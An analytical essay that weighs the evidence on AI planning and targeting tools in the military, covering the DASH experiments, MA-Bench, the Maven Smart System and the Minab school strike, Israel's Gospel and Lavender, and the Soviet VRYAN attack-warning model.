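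The architecture is a proposal without test results, and parts of it look risky. It wargames the friendly options against the enemy's most likely course of action. At our river, that would mean testing every defence against a dawn assault on the bridge, and a plan that left the shallow water in the south unguarded might rank first. Park and colleagues also suggest that the same model could generate options for both sides, which would remove the separation between planners and intelligence officers. A single model could miss the same weakness both when it drafts the defence and when it plays the attacker.

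*IFPV* (2026) puts more emphasis on the opponent. Several language-model agents draft a plan in stages, and a simulated adversary then tests it. In simulations, this raised mission success by 19.4% and cut operational costs by 41.7% compared with a language model that wrote the plan in one step. The improvement could come from the staged drafting as well as the adversary, and the comparison doesn't include a human staff.

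### Choosing the start time

Neither of COA-GPT's commands contains a time, so all of its units set off when the game begins. In a real operation, someone must also decide when to start. Higher headquarters makes that decision for many units. For example, the sample order in Park and colleagues' paper requires a battalion to seize its objective at 06:00. Whoever sets the time has to consider the troops' readiness, their supplies, weather, light, enemy reinforcements and surprise.

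Suppose our brigade has decided to let the enemy cross the river before counterattacking on the near bank. At midnight the enemy has 20 vehicles across and is ferrying five more each hour. The brigade's own vehicles become ready gradually through the night as they arrive, refuel and load ammunition.

| Start time | Brigade vehicles ready | Enemy vehicles across | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 02:00 | 30 | 30 | 1.0 |
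| 04:00 | 60 | 40 | 1.5 |
| 06:00 | 90 | 50 | 1.8 |
| 08:00 | 100 | 60 | 1.7 |
| 10:00 | 100 | 70 | 1.4 |

Until 06:00, the brigade gains from waiting because its force grows faster than the enemy's. After that, nearly all its vehicles are ready, so each further hour mainly helps the enemy.

Software can calculate the brigade's column fairly well from distances, road capacity, refuelling times and stocks. The result depends on accurate inputs, and forces often miss their planned start, as Grabo's figures on late attacks showed. If the ammunition trucks come two hours late, the brigade has only 60 vehicles ready at 06:00 and 90 at 08:00, so the best start is 08:00, with a ratio of 1.5. Redoing this table whenever a convoy reports a delay may be among the most useful jobs for such software, because an exhausted staff at three in the morning may not manage it.

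The enemy's column is less certain because, although the capacity of the ferries is a physical limit, the enemy commander chooses how many vehicles to send. Planners therefore need the kind of probability estimate described in the previous section. Astronomers can calculate daylight, moonlight and tides years ahead, but weather forecasts are useful for several days at best and come as probabilities.

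Even a perfect table wouldn't be enough to choose the time of attack. If the sun rises at 06:00, an attack at 04:00 gains two hours of darkness but has a ratio of only 1.5. Whether the darkness is worth the lower ratio depends on which side fights better at night, and staffs can learn this only in part from exercise records.

Surprise is the hardest factor to calculate because it depends on what the enemy expects. An enemy staff with similar information could work out the same table and be ready at 06:00. One solution from game theory is to choose randomly among several start times, with probabilities that leave the enemy nothing to gain from guessing. But setting those probabilities requires a value for every combination of attack time and enemy preparation, and nobody has reliable values.

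For the Normandy landings of 1944, Allied planners wanted moonlight for the airborne troops and a low tide soon after dawn, which would expose the obstacles on the beaches. They could calculate well in advance that 5, 6 and 7 June would offer both, but not what the weather would be. Eisenhower postponed the landings from 5 to 6 June because of a storm, then went ahead on a forecast of a short improvement. German commanders thought an invasion unlikely in such conditions, and Rommel had gone home to Germany. The poor weather made the crossing harder but helped the Allies achieve surprise, an advantage that a program ranking dates by sea conditions alone would have missed.

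### Speed and quality in the DASH experiments

In 2025 the US Air Force ran three experiments called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Software teams built planning tools, and the organisers compared the tools' output with human operators' work. The Air Force claimed that AI made planning seven times faster in DASH 1 without causing more mistakes, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025).

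At DASH 2, held in Las Vegas that August, the task was to plan strikes on given targets with given aircraft and weapons. Major General Robert Claude told reporters that human staff produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds. That is about 400 times as many plans per minute. Shephard Media's *US Air Force DASH 2 experiment compares AI and human judgement* reports another early result, that machines created 30 times more options than human-only teams. The U.S. Department of War reported that two vendors each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. These figures evidently count different things, but all measure speed or quantity.

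There is less evidence on quality. The department said the software was as accurate as humans, and that in one case changing a single algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to over 90%. Claude was more cautious, saying that not all the AI plans were viable and that the errors were subtle, such as neglecting the right sensor for particular weather. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* contrasts his remarks with an enthusiastic Air Force press release from a few days earlier.

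If 70% of 6,000 plans were valid, 1,800 would be faulty. An officer who spent one minute on each plan would need 100 hours to review them all. A headquarters would therefore have to filter the plans with more software or review only a few, and how well it chose those plans would matter more than how fast the software generated them.

DASH 3 followed in September with broader problems, such as long-range strikes and moving aircraft to other bases. Six industry teams and one Air Force team worked with American, Canadian and British operators. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), the Air Force's own account, reports that AI systems generated options in under a minute and that 97% of the best systems' options were viable and tactically valid. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their options met that standard.

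Comparing the best systems with typical human performance favours the software. Henley does not say who judged the plans, how many they judged, or whether they knew which ones came from people. The 48% is also surprisingly low for trained operators, particularly since the software had only matched people in DASH 2. This may be because "viable" meant meeting a list of constraints on fuel, timing and routes. A program that enforces every constraint would do very well on such a test, but the score would be little evidence of whether the plan could defeat an enemy who reacts.

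The simulation could not fully include weather either, so the organisers manually announced effects such as delays and closed airfields. The 97% figure therefore doesn't show whether developers had fixed the kind of weather-related mistake Claude reported from DASH 2.

First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in DASH 3 and began as a sceptic, called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. Her claim is more modest than the official figures and easier to believe. Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense reports how long operators took to find and fix the remaining 20%, a figure needed to judge how much time the tools save.

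### Wargames at the staff colleges

The US Army Command and General Staff College trains mid-career officers in planning. *Training as the Key Proving Ground for AI Enablement* (Delaporte, 2026) quotes a January 2026 article about a wargame held there in November 2025. According to the article, AI helped participants complete more work and helped novice planners apply doctrine more deeply. The article calls for making AI-based wargames the default in the college's planning exercises from the 2026–27 academic year, with training in how to check and override the output.

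Delaporte doesn't report how many people took part, whether there was a comparison group, or who judged quality. The finding about doctrine is also ambiguous, because a tool that can retrieve doctrine will put more of it into a plan whether or not the novice understands it. A better test would have the same officers plan another operation without the tool and compare them with officers who had never used it.

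Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, report less favourable experiences from the US Army War College. On 18 July 2025, a team in a course for theatre army staff officers played a game set in the Pacific. As soon as the rules allowed, the team asked for a solution from Donovan, a Scale AI planning assistant that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources, which the players noticed only after about thirty minutes. Even then, one of them deferred to the software, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf say the team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

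In an exercise on 1 July, army strategists in training had to propose a US response to a Chinese cyberattack. Neither their proposals nor the output of the AI tool Donovan mentioned Taiwan. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative AI cannot make the leaps of reasoning that unprecedented situations require. One omission is too little evidence for that conclusion, especially since the students made it too. Taiwan also appears constantly in published writing about conflict between China and the United States, so a lack of precedent is an odd explanation for the omission.

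Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal. They describe no control group in either game, and a team without AI can also become attached to a bad first idea. Still, a quick draft can waste time. In the July 18 game, the players received a plan almost at once, then spent half an hour working from it before they discovered they lacked the resources to carry it out.

### Do more options lead to better plans?

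The best argument for option generators is that human staffs consider few alternatives. Gallitelli notes that they can typically evaluate only two or three courses of action, while a system like COA-GPT could generate dozens from the same starting position. A staff that tests more plans has a better chance of finding a good one. A simulation may also reveal a conflict within a plan in minutes, before officers have worked on the details for hours.

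However, a long list of options may contain very few ideas. Four flight routes, five departure times, five combinations of supporting aircraft and three weapons make 300 different strike plans, but a commander might reasonably regard them as one plan with different settings. Each of the two DASH 2 vendors also produced 300 solutions per problem, and the published DASH results don't show how varied the options were.

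Defenders of these tools can reply that small variations are useful when a route closes or a tanker aircraft breaks down. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the DASH work, argues similarly in Henley's account that exploring many options keeps alternatives open as the situation changes. Planners can also ask for plans that differ more, such as one that holds the riverbank, one that gives it up and one that attacks across it. This seems a reasonable answer, but a person still supplies the most important differences between the plans.

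Doctrine causes a related problem, because a program that follows it closely will tend to produce the plan expected by an enemy who has read the same manuals. Park and colleagues' architecture also uses enemy doctrine to place undetected units on the map. If the enemy has put its artillery somewhere unusual, the system will test every option against the wrong map. Gallitelli also sees an advantage in doctrine, which keeps plans up to a common standard when planners are inexperienced, tired or short of time. Human staffs rely on it for the same reason. Built-in doctrine may therefore prevent many bad plans while making an original one less likely, a trade-off that suits an inexperienced staff better than an excellent one.

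A plan can also reflect poor judgement even if it is polished. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 language models on mission analysis, in which a staff works out its tasks, limits, risks and open questions before drafting options. For each of ten invented crises, the models read a packet of ten to twelve documents and wrote a brief. Another language model graded the briefs against 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements that planning experts had prepared.

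The best model got 62% of the items right. Across the main group of 16 models, the pass rate was 58% for requirements answered directly in a single document, but 33% for judgements that the model had to infer. The models were good at listing constraints (72%) but poor at identifying decision points (38%) and the information a commander still needed (31%). Decision points and missing information matter for timing because they determine when a commander should change the plan and what to look for beforehand.

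At least 60% of the failures were omissions. In one case, the documents named seven partner governments, but the brief mentioned only "willing regional partners". A staff could not use that phrase to request a port or an airfield, though a reader would find nothing wrong with it. The models also made three to five mistakes per brief that the experts had specifically warned against, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact.

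These results need some caution. Human planners wrote no briefs for comparison, so a real staff might also miss many of the requirements. A 3,000-word limit cut many briefs short, and scores rose without it. Four trained planners checked the grading on a sample of 190 items. Where a majority of them agreed, the grading model matched their judgment on 78% of items, but the planners often disagreed among themselves. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues also acknowledge they have not shown that a higher score means a better mission analysis.

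To address the omissions, Wilcox and Metcalf recommend that people think the problem through first and then use AI to look for their blind spots. They also want officers' training to include seeing models fail, and they want officers to stop using the models when they no longer understand their own plan. These steps would reduce the risk of getting stuck on a machine's first draft, but they won't catch everything. In the cyberattack exercise, the students and the software had the same blind spot.

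### Thunderforge

The US military is nevertheless working to bring these tools to its largest headquarters. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that adapts commercial technology for the armed forces, announced a prototype contract with Scale AI for Thunderforge. The project, in which Anduril and Microsoft are partners, aims to use language models, AI agents and simulations to help commands plan campaigns, allocate resources across a theatre and assess strategy. Its first intended users were the commands responsible for the Indo-Pacific and Europe.

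The announcement describes what the Pentagon wanted to buy and contains no test results. Scale AI researchers also led the work on MA-Bench, but its scores can't show how well Thunderforge plans a campaign. The benchmark tested general-purpose models on one planning step, without Thunderforge's simulations or the officers who would correct its output.

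## What is known about AI advice to commanders in recent wars?

Thunderforge is a prototype, but US forces already use another AI decision support system, the Maven Smart System, in combat. More information is public about Maven than about any comparable system, though much of it comes from officers who championed the software, the company that sells it and officials who spoke anonymously.

### From drone video to command system

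In April 2017 Robert Work, the US deputy secretary of defense, set up Project Maven to search drone video with software, because American drones were recording more than analysts could watch. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that some footage was never reviewed. Google worked on the project at first but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, a data integration company, replaced it and has been the main industry partner since.

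The project's founding director, the Marine colonel Drew Cukor, wanted to connect intelligence work more closely with operations. According to Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, he found a partner in the 18th Airborne Corps, an army formation that deploys at short notice. The corps developed the Maven Smart System through the Scarlet Dragon exercises, which progressed from simulations to live fire at practice targets. Developers revised the software every 90 days. When soldiers noticed that an image-recognition algorithm worsened as the weather changed, they worked with the developers to improve it.

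US forces used Maven in 2022 to locate Russian equipment for Ukraine, and in February 2024 to narrow down targets for more than 85 airstrikes in Iraq and Syria. Breaking Defense's *AI ‘unchained’* (2025) reports that Maven has 20,000 active users. CSIS estimates that the number has since grown to about 80,000, but the estimate extrapolates from Palantir's claim that users double every six months. Katrina Manson, a journalist who wrote a book on the project, put the number of US personnel using Maven at close to 25,000 in March 2026.

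On 9 March 2026, nine days after the war with Iran began, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that the Maven Smart System become a programme of record, which means it is formally approved and has its own entry in the Pentagon's budget. He also moved its oversight to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. The budget request for 2027 includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system, the Joint Fires Network. These steps commit the Pentagon to Maven for the long term, but they aren't evidence of how good its advice is.

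The Marine Corps followed with a licence for the whole service. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that all Marine commands, including the reserves, have been able to open accounts on any network they may use since 1 October 2026. Before that, only selected units had access, through a secret network. Much of Maven's daily use is ordinary staff work. Marines now file their situation reports through a Maven application, and DefenseScoop describes an army intelligence battalion that uses Maven to track personnel and equipment.

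### What an operator sees

Maven shows an operator a map that combines many sources of data, 179 of them in 2024 at Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East. Image-recognition models search live drone and satellite pictures and draw yellow boxes around possible targets. The operator selects a target, a step that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, summed up in a 2026 demonstration as "Left click, right click, left click." The software then proposes aircraft or other weapons that could strike the target and ranks them by comparing time to strike, distance and fuel. The operator picks one, sends the order and watches the result on the same screen.

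Maven makes two different kinds of recommendation. Software can rank aircraft by distance and fuel well if the data are right, but it is much more prone to error when deciding whether a shape in a picture is a missile launcher. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) cites Pentagon data that put Maven's accuracy in identifying objects at roughly 60%. Accuracy varies with weather and terrain, but if it is anywhere near that level, a person has to check the objects Maven identifies.

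In Probasco's account, intelligence analysts review the highlighted images, decision-makers choose among the targets, and the chain of command approves the request before a unit fires. Maven passes the request along. In the public demonstrations that CSIS describes, one user selects a target and orders the strike. Demonstrations can leave out the approvals, so they are weak evidence of wartime practice. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence institute RUSI, concludes that the degree of human oversight in the Iran campaign "remains unclear".

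Large language models came later and run through a Palantir product called the Artificial Intelligence Platform, which lets staff ask questions about uploaded documents, build assistants and create small programs without writing code. Another tool helps officials decide which intelligence they may share with allies. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), told Manson that language models can find patterns over time in thousands of detections and help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop courses of action.

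Anthropic's Claude was the first such model on the classified networks. The Pentagon ordered its removal in early 2026 after a dispute over the terms of use. Defense One (2026) objects to press accounts that suggest Claude itself runs operations at Central Command, because Claude is one component of the larger Maven system.

### The war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. CSIS calls this a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. Terrill reports that officials cited more than 2,000 targets in 96 hours, which leaves only about 1,000 for the next three days. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* gives a White House count of over 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day.

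The pace of strikes fell by two thirds after the first day, which suggests that the software was not the main limit on their number. Strikes also require aircraft, missiles and crews, and the opening attack could draw on a target list that staff had prepared before the war. Al-Monitor (2026) says it is safe to assume that Maven played a central role, but notes that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on its performance.

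The most specific claims come from anonymous sources who spoke to The Washington Post. According to The Decoder's summary of that report, Maven suggested hundreds of targets, ranked them by importance and supplied precise coordinates. Even on this account, the system may not have proposed most of the first day's targets. Officials and reporters also credit different language models. CSIS says Claude had powered Maven's language functions until then, while Stanley credited a government version of xAI's Grok with helping to strike the 2,000 targets. Both models may have been in use. Terrill links the 2,000 figure to coverage of a lawsuit over an AI data centre in Mississippi, where officials may have wanted to stress the military value of such systems.

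### The school in Minab

On the first day, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The Pentagon began a full investigation in March. It had not published the results by 23 October, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The most detailed account is a Bloomberg investigation that appeared in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). It is based on unnamed officials, some of them directly involved in the inquiry.

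The school stood on land that had been part of a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images show that walls separated it from the compound by 2017, and a 2018 image shows a soccer pitch and play markings. In 2019 a US analyst recorded changes at the site, but in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed a military facility. Staff loaded the old entry into Maven with other possible targets, and the site became a recommended target for the first day.

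Preparing a target list, including an assessment of how each target serves the operation, had taken hours in earlier conflicts, but with Maven much of the work took several minutes. Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, though it isn't clear why. The command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one after cuts by Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, and nobody from such a team reviewed the site. Such a review was not mandatory, and the officials could not tell whether it would have raised doubts about the school.

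Former military officials quoted by Military Times blame humans, not AI, and RUSI also calls the strike a human error. Palantir says that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. They are probably right about where the false information came from. Outdated records can cause such disasters without any AI, as in 1999, when US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade partly because American databases still had its previous address.

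The software may still have contributed to the error. If staff believed that Maven was checking the intelligence, they had less reason to check it themselves, and when a target list is produced in minutes, people have few chances to notice a playground. After the strike, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the function has already caught some anomalies. This suggests an automated check was feasible, although it might not have found the analyst's note, which was in an unconnected system. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* points out that nothing published so far shows the software choosing the school on its own.

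One investigated strike is also not enough to tell whether Maven made errors more or less common. That would require comparing the share of mistaken targets with and without the software, and the Pentagon has published neither figure. Even if the share stayed the same, mistakes would increase tenfold if the number of strikes did.

### Where the figures on speed come from

Articles about Maven often report that it lets 20 people do the work of 2,000. The claim seems to come from Probasco's August 2024 report, in which she writes that the 18th Airborne Corps, with roughly 20 people in its targeting cell, matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000. Her team interviewed people from the corps, the Pentagon and the contractors, and watched one exercise. She doesn't define that performance, because the report is about how the system came about and she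 considered operational details unfit to publish.

The corps achieved this in exercises, while the 2003 cell was fighting a war. It is also unclear whether both headcounts include the people who collect and label the images. According to Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site relaying a report in The Economist, Joe O'Callaghan, the retired colonel who led Maven's development at the corps, said that a staff a tenth of the usual size could use the system to plan a campaign as large as the Iraq War. His claim implies a tenfold saving, while the comparison with the 2003 cell implies a hundredfold one. Both could be true, because planning a war and running a targeting cell are different tasks.

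The figure of 1,000 recommendations an hour also appears in Probasco's report, as an aim. Army leaders hoped that units would one day make 1,000 good decisions an hour, and she counts both choosing and dismissing a target as a decision. NDTV's *When Death Strikes 900 Times In 12 Hours* (2026) describes this as sorting 1,000 objects into friend or foe. Vision of Humanity says the aim seems to have been achieved, based on Admiral Cooper's remark that AI tools turn hours of work into seconds, but that remark gave no hourly number. The first day in Iran averaged about 42 targets an hour, but this counts targets struck, not decisions. In 2024 a senior targeting officer told Manson that he could decide on 80 targets an hour with Maven and 30 without it. This is one person's estimate, but it compares the same task with and without the software.

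CSIS repeats an even larger estimate from Manson's book, where an anonymous NGA official says that image recognition made targeting ten times faster and language models make it another five times faster. Together they would make it fifty times faster, but nobody has published measurements that would let outsiders check this.

Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), used the phrase "no human hands" in June 2025 to describe intelligence products made by AI. He explains in Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’* that the agency puts a standard notice on these products so that commanders, the defense secretary and the president know no person has touched them. The label reads "machine-generated GEOINT" (Freedberg, 2025), where GEOINT is the military's abbreviation for intelligence from images and maps. Whitworth's remark is good evidence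 that such products circulate, but it concerns how the agency makes them, and people may still check them before acting.

### The Gospel and Lavender

The Israeli army has used a system called the Gospel to recommend buildings and other sites to bomb. A human analyst decides whether to pass each recommendation on. Aviv Kochavi, the army's former chief, said that the system produced 100 targets a day in the war of May 2021 and that the army attacked half of them, whereas analysts had previously found about 50 a year in Gaza. At that rate, the army would have attacked about 550 of the system's targets over the eleven-day war, but the American public broadcaster NPR reported that only about 200 of the 1,500 targets Israel struck came from the Gospel. The two counts may use different definitions, but the discrepancy is a reason to treat Kochavi's figures with caution.

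The Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a US think tank, reviewed the 2021 war and found that the training data was flawed because analysts had discarded intelligence on sites they judged not to be targets. A program trained on the remaining data cannot learn how often a suspicious sign appears at buildings that are not targets, which is needed to calculate the sign's likelihood ratio.

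In April 2024, the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published the testimony of six intelligence officers about the Israeli army's Lavender system. The officers said that Lavender at one point listed as many as 37,000 Palestinian men as suspected members of Hamas or Islamic Jihad, and that the army approved its wide use after it proved about 90% accurate on a sample. If the sample was representative, some 3,700 men were on the list by mistake. One officer said he spent 20 seconds on each target.

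The army replied that some of the claims were baseless and that it uses no AI system to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said its directives require analysts to verify independently that every target is lawful. Both sides agree that a database existed, but they disagree about whether officers treated its entries as leads to check or as final judgments. Six consistent testimonies are serious evidence of what those officers saw, and a directive doesn't prove that units under pressure followed it. But outsiders have no records to measure how often officers treated the entries as final.

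### Ukraine's battlefield data

Ukrainian forces use data systems mainly to share a picture of the front. Volunteers started the best-known system, Delta, and the defence ministry later took it over. Delta puts reports from drones, satellites, sensors and soldiers on one map. Another program, GIS Arta, helps assign reported targets to suitable artillery nearby. These systems inform many local decisions about where to look and what to shoot at, and a brigade commander could use Delta's map to judge where an assault is forming.

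Ihor Matviyuk, who directs a Ukrainian company that makes partly autonomous drones, told Military Times that automatic targeting catches less than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. He was speaking about drones, but software that maps enemy forces from the same kind of images would face the same difficulty, and could show an area as empty when troops are hidden there.

### Advice on when to attack

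Nearly all of this evidence concerns finding, ranking and striking targets. Far less of it covers AI systems advising commanders on a whole plan, and none of it documents an AI system advising leaders on when to attack or when to expect an attack.

A few reports describe uses of AI that are closer to planning. RUSI says AI tools in Maven can help create, test and prioritise courses of action. Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that Central Command used Claude for "simulating battle scenarios" as well as for intelligence assessments. A source in the Washington Post report, quoted on the link blog skybrian, said Maven and Claude were turning "weeks-long battle planning into real-time operations". Defense One mentions similar reports about the capture of the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro in January 2026. None of these accounts describes a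 plan that the software proposed, the alternatives to it, or why the commander accepted or rejected it.

The officials who spoke to Bloomberg about Minab said that the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming assault on Iran in the last days of February, and Central Command had to finish its target list in the time left. In their account, Maven helped the staff meet a deadline rather than helping leaders choose one. Someone may also have used software to compare dates without this being reported, since governments would keep such advice secret and, after Minab, Congress and the press had good reason to ask about targets first.

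## What happened when a Soviet computer model measured the danger of attack?

Decades before Maven, the Soviet Union used a computer model to assess the danger of attack. The KGB, the Soviet security and foreign intelligence service, ran the model from 1979 and called it VRYAN, a Russian acronym for "surprise nuclear missile attack". It was meant to warn the Politburo, the small committee of party leaders who governed the country, when American superiority was so great that the United States might strike first.

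Most figures about the model come from the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board's *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret study that the US government partly declassified in 2015. The board read hundreds of documents and interviewed more than 75 American and British officials. Its report qualifies many statements about VRYAN with "reportedly", and the published version blacks out the sources. Because the KGB's archives remain largely closed, outsiders can't easily check the figures.

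### How the score worked

The KGB began developing VRYAN in the mid-1970s, when it was finding the balance between the two sides harder to judge. It reportedly told the Politburo that it could not assess this balance without a computer. The database had 40,000 weighted elements, based on the military, political and economic factors that Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 employees entered new data, and the State Planning Committee supplied secret figures on the budget, the workforce, natural resources and currency reserves.

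The program reduced all this to one score for Soviet power, with American power fixed at 100. KGB experts considered the Soviet Union safe from a first strike at 60 but wanted 70 for a comfortable margin. They regarded 40 as critical. The Politburo reportedly received the results once a month. Some in the KGB had hoped that technical progress would raise the score, but by 1984 it had fallen to 45.

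If the score fell below 40, the KGB and the military leadership were supposed to warn the political leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security. The board also reports a claim, from a source redacted in the published version, that the Soviet Union would then launch a preemptive attack within a few weeks. However, the board found no military plan tied to the model and no evidence that the Politburo ever made contingency plans based on the scores. It could not tell how much VRYAN influenced the Politburo's thinking. As far as anyone has shown, a score below 40 would have led to a warning, and people would have decided how to respond.

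### The assumptions behind the number

VRYAN compared the strength of two countries. To infer the danger of attack from that comparison, KGB analysts assumed that a United States with decisive overall superiority might be inclined to launch a surprise attack. Without that assumption, a score of 45 describes two economies and two armed forces but gives no warning of an attack.

There was evidence against the premise. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it kept a large lead for years afterwards without attacking the Soviet Union. Soviet leaders were more likely to think of June 1941, when Germany attacked them by surprise. But Germany had fewer tanks and aircraft than the Soviet Union and less than half its population, so an index like VRYAN would probably have rated the Soviet Union as safe just before that attack.

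The weights mattered a great deal too. Suppose Soviet military power was 80% of the American level and Soviet economic power 30%. The same facts then give very different scores:

| Weight of military power | Weight of economic power | Score | KGB's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 60 | Safe |
| 30% | 70% | 45 | Close to critical |
| 20% | 80% | 40 | Critical |

These numbers are invented, since the real elements and weights are still secret, but any index of this kind has the same problem. Adding more elements doesn't solve it, because someone must still decide how many tanks are worth a billion roubles of currency reserves.

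The model fixed American power at 100, so the Soviet score was a ratio that could fall without any loss of Soviet strength. If Soviet power stayed constant and American power grew by a third, a score of 60 would drop to 45. A boom in the American computer industry could therefore bring the Soviet Union closer to the critical level even if the United States had made no preparations for war.

The thresholds had no visible basis in experience, because nobody had ever launched a surprise nuclear attack. The KGB had no cases to show whether the danger began at 40, at 20 or at no particular score. Overall power is also a poor measure of nuclear deterrence, which depends on how many weapons would survive an attack. The board cites American simulations meant to approximate VRYAN, in which Soviet forces hit by surprise could deliver only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads that their war aims required.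 That shortfall would have alarmed a Soviet general, but the remaining 1,500 or so warheads were enough to devastate the United States, provided that a leader survived to order their launch. The Soviet Union could be "dangerously inferior" by the KGB's standards and still have a strong deterrent.

### Project RYaN and the demand for warning signs

The KGB also searched for direct signs of an attack. Historians usually call this effort Project RYaN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack"; the longer name, VRYaN, adds the word for "surprise". Documents use both names, which makes it easy to confuse the collection effort with the computer model. The model's score depended on slow changes in national strength, while the collectors looked for preparations that might precede a strike by days, because the KGB estimated that NATO would need seven to ten days between a preliminary decision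 and the attack.

In 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told a conference of his officers that Ronald Reagan's new administration was preparing for war. He ordered a special KGB institute to list the intelligence to be collected by November, although the institute asked for more time. In February 1983 headquarters told its stations in NATO countries to report every two weeks, even if they had nothing new.

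In *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), the historian Simon Miles describes the indicators from East German records. Officers were to look for unusually full car parks at government buildings in Washington, officials abruptly leaving dinners and receptions, large blood drives, mass slaughter of livestock, and museums closing to move their collections. Some of these signs might well precede a nuclear war, but most are also common in peacetime, so they are weak evidence.

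The way such evidence was collected weakened it further. Officers in London who did not believe an attack was imminent sent alarming reports anyway, because Moscow demanded them. In March 1984 the station took a British newspaper story about a cruise missile exercise and sent it as a top-priority cable marked "of strategic importance", without naming the source. Headquarters praised another London report, about a local campaign for blood donors, as especially interesting. It also ranked the allied services by how well they met the requirement and called Czechoslovak reporting on the US civil defence agency "priceless".

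The board describes a "self-reinforcing cycle" in which leaders' fear led to more reports, and the reports added to the fear. If officers have to file signs of war every two weeks, Moscow will receive such signs whether or not anyone is preparing an attack, so their arrival should hardly change its estimate of the danger. Adding collectors would produce still more reports, and an analyst who forgets why there are so many will conclude that the danger is growing.

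The evidence for this cycle is uneven. Most of the detailed examples of what officers sent and what headquarters praised come from one station, London, where Oleg Gordievsky was both a KGB officer and a British agent. Nobody has produced a record of a Politburo member becoming more afraid after reading a RYaN report, so the idea that the reports increased the leaders' fear remains a plausible inference.

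### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Fear of an attack can become a reason to attack. In the late 1950s the American economist Thomas Schelling analysed this problem, which he called the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. He imagined a householder with a gun who meets an armed burglar at night. Both would prefer that the burglar leave, but each may shoot only because he thinks the other is about to.

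In a simple version, a country would lose 100 if it were struck first and 60 if it struck first, because the enemy would still retaliate with whatever survived. It would lose nothing in peace. If the country waits and believes the chance of an enemy attack is p, its expected loss is p × 100. Striking first therefore looks better once p exceeds 60%. If striking first would lose it only 30, that threshold falls to 30%.

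| Believed chance of enemy attack | Average cost of waiting | If striking first costs 60 | If striking first costs 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 | Wait | Wait |
| 40% | 40 | Wait | Strike |
| 70% | 70 | Strike | Strike |

The formula resembles the rule for deciding when to mobilise, but here acting makes war certain. The calculation also leaves out options such as negotiating, hiding the missiles or launching them only after radar detects an attack. Still, it explains why vulnerable weapons are dangerous for both sides. A country that can destroy most of its enemy's missiles on the ground gains a lot by striking first. If both sides keep enough weapons on hidden submarines, striking first might bring a loss of 95, and the threshold rises to 95%.

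VRYAN could not supply the probability that this calculation needs. Even if the model had proved that the Soviet Union was inferior, the chance of attack would depend on how likely a superior United States was to strike. One leader might put that likelihood at 70%, above both thresholds in the table, and another at 2%, far below them. VRYAN could not resolve this difference with its 40,000 elements, because the KGB had assumed an answer from the start.

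Precautions can push both sides toward the threshold even when neither wants a war. Suppose two rivals each believe there is a 10% chance that the other will attack. One of them puts its bombers on alert out of caution. The other side's analysts think that such a step precedes 90% of attacks but also occurs in 30% of tense periods that don't lead to an attack, so they triple the odds, and their estimate rises to 25%. On their advice, their country readies its missiles, which raises the first country's estimate to 25% as well. A second round of precautions takes both estimates to 50%, and a third takes them to 75%. Striking first looks better after two rounds if the threshold is 30%, and after three if it is 60%.

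The analysts mistakenly treat each new step as independent evidence. If the rival readies its missiles in response to one's own alert, it would probably have done so whether or not it was planning an attack, so the estimate should barely change. But an analyst can correct for this only if he knows what his own forces have been doing. The board found that many US officials could not match secret American military activity with Soviet moves that might have been responses to it.

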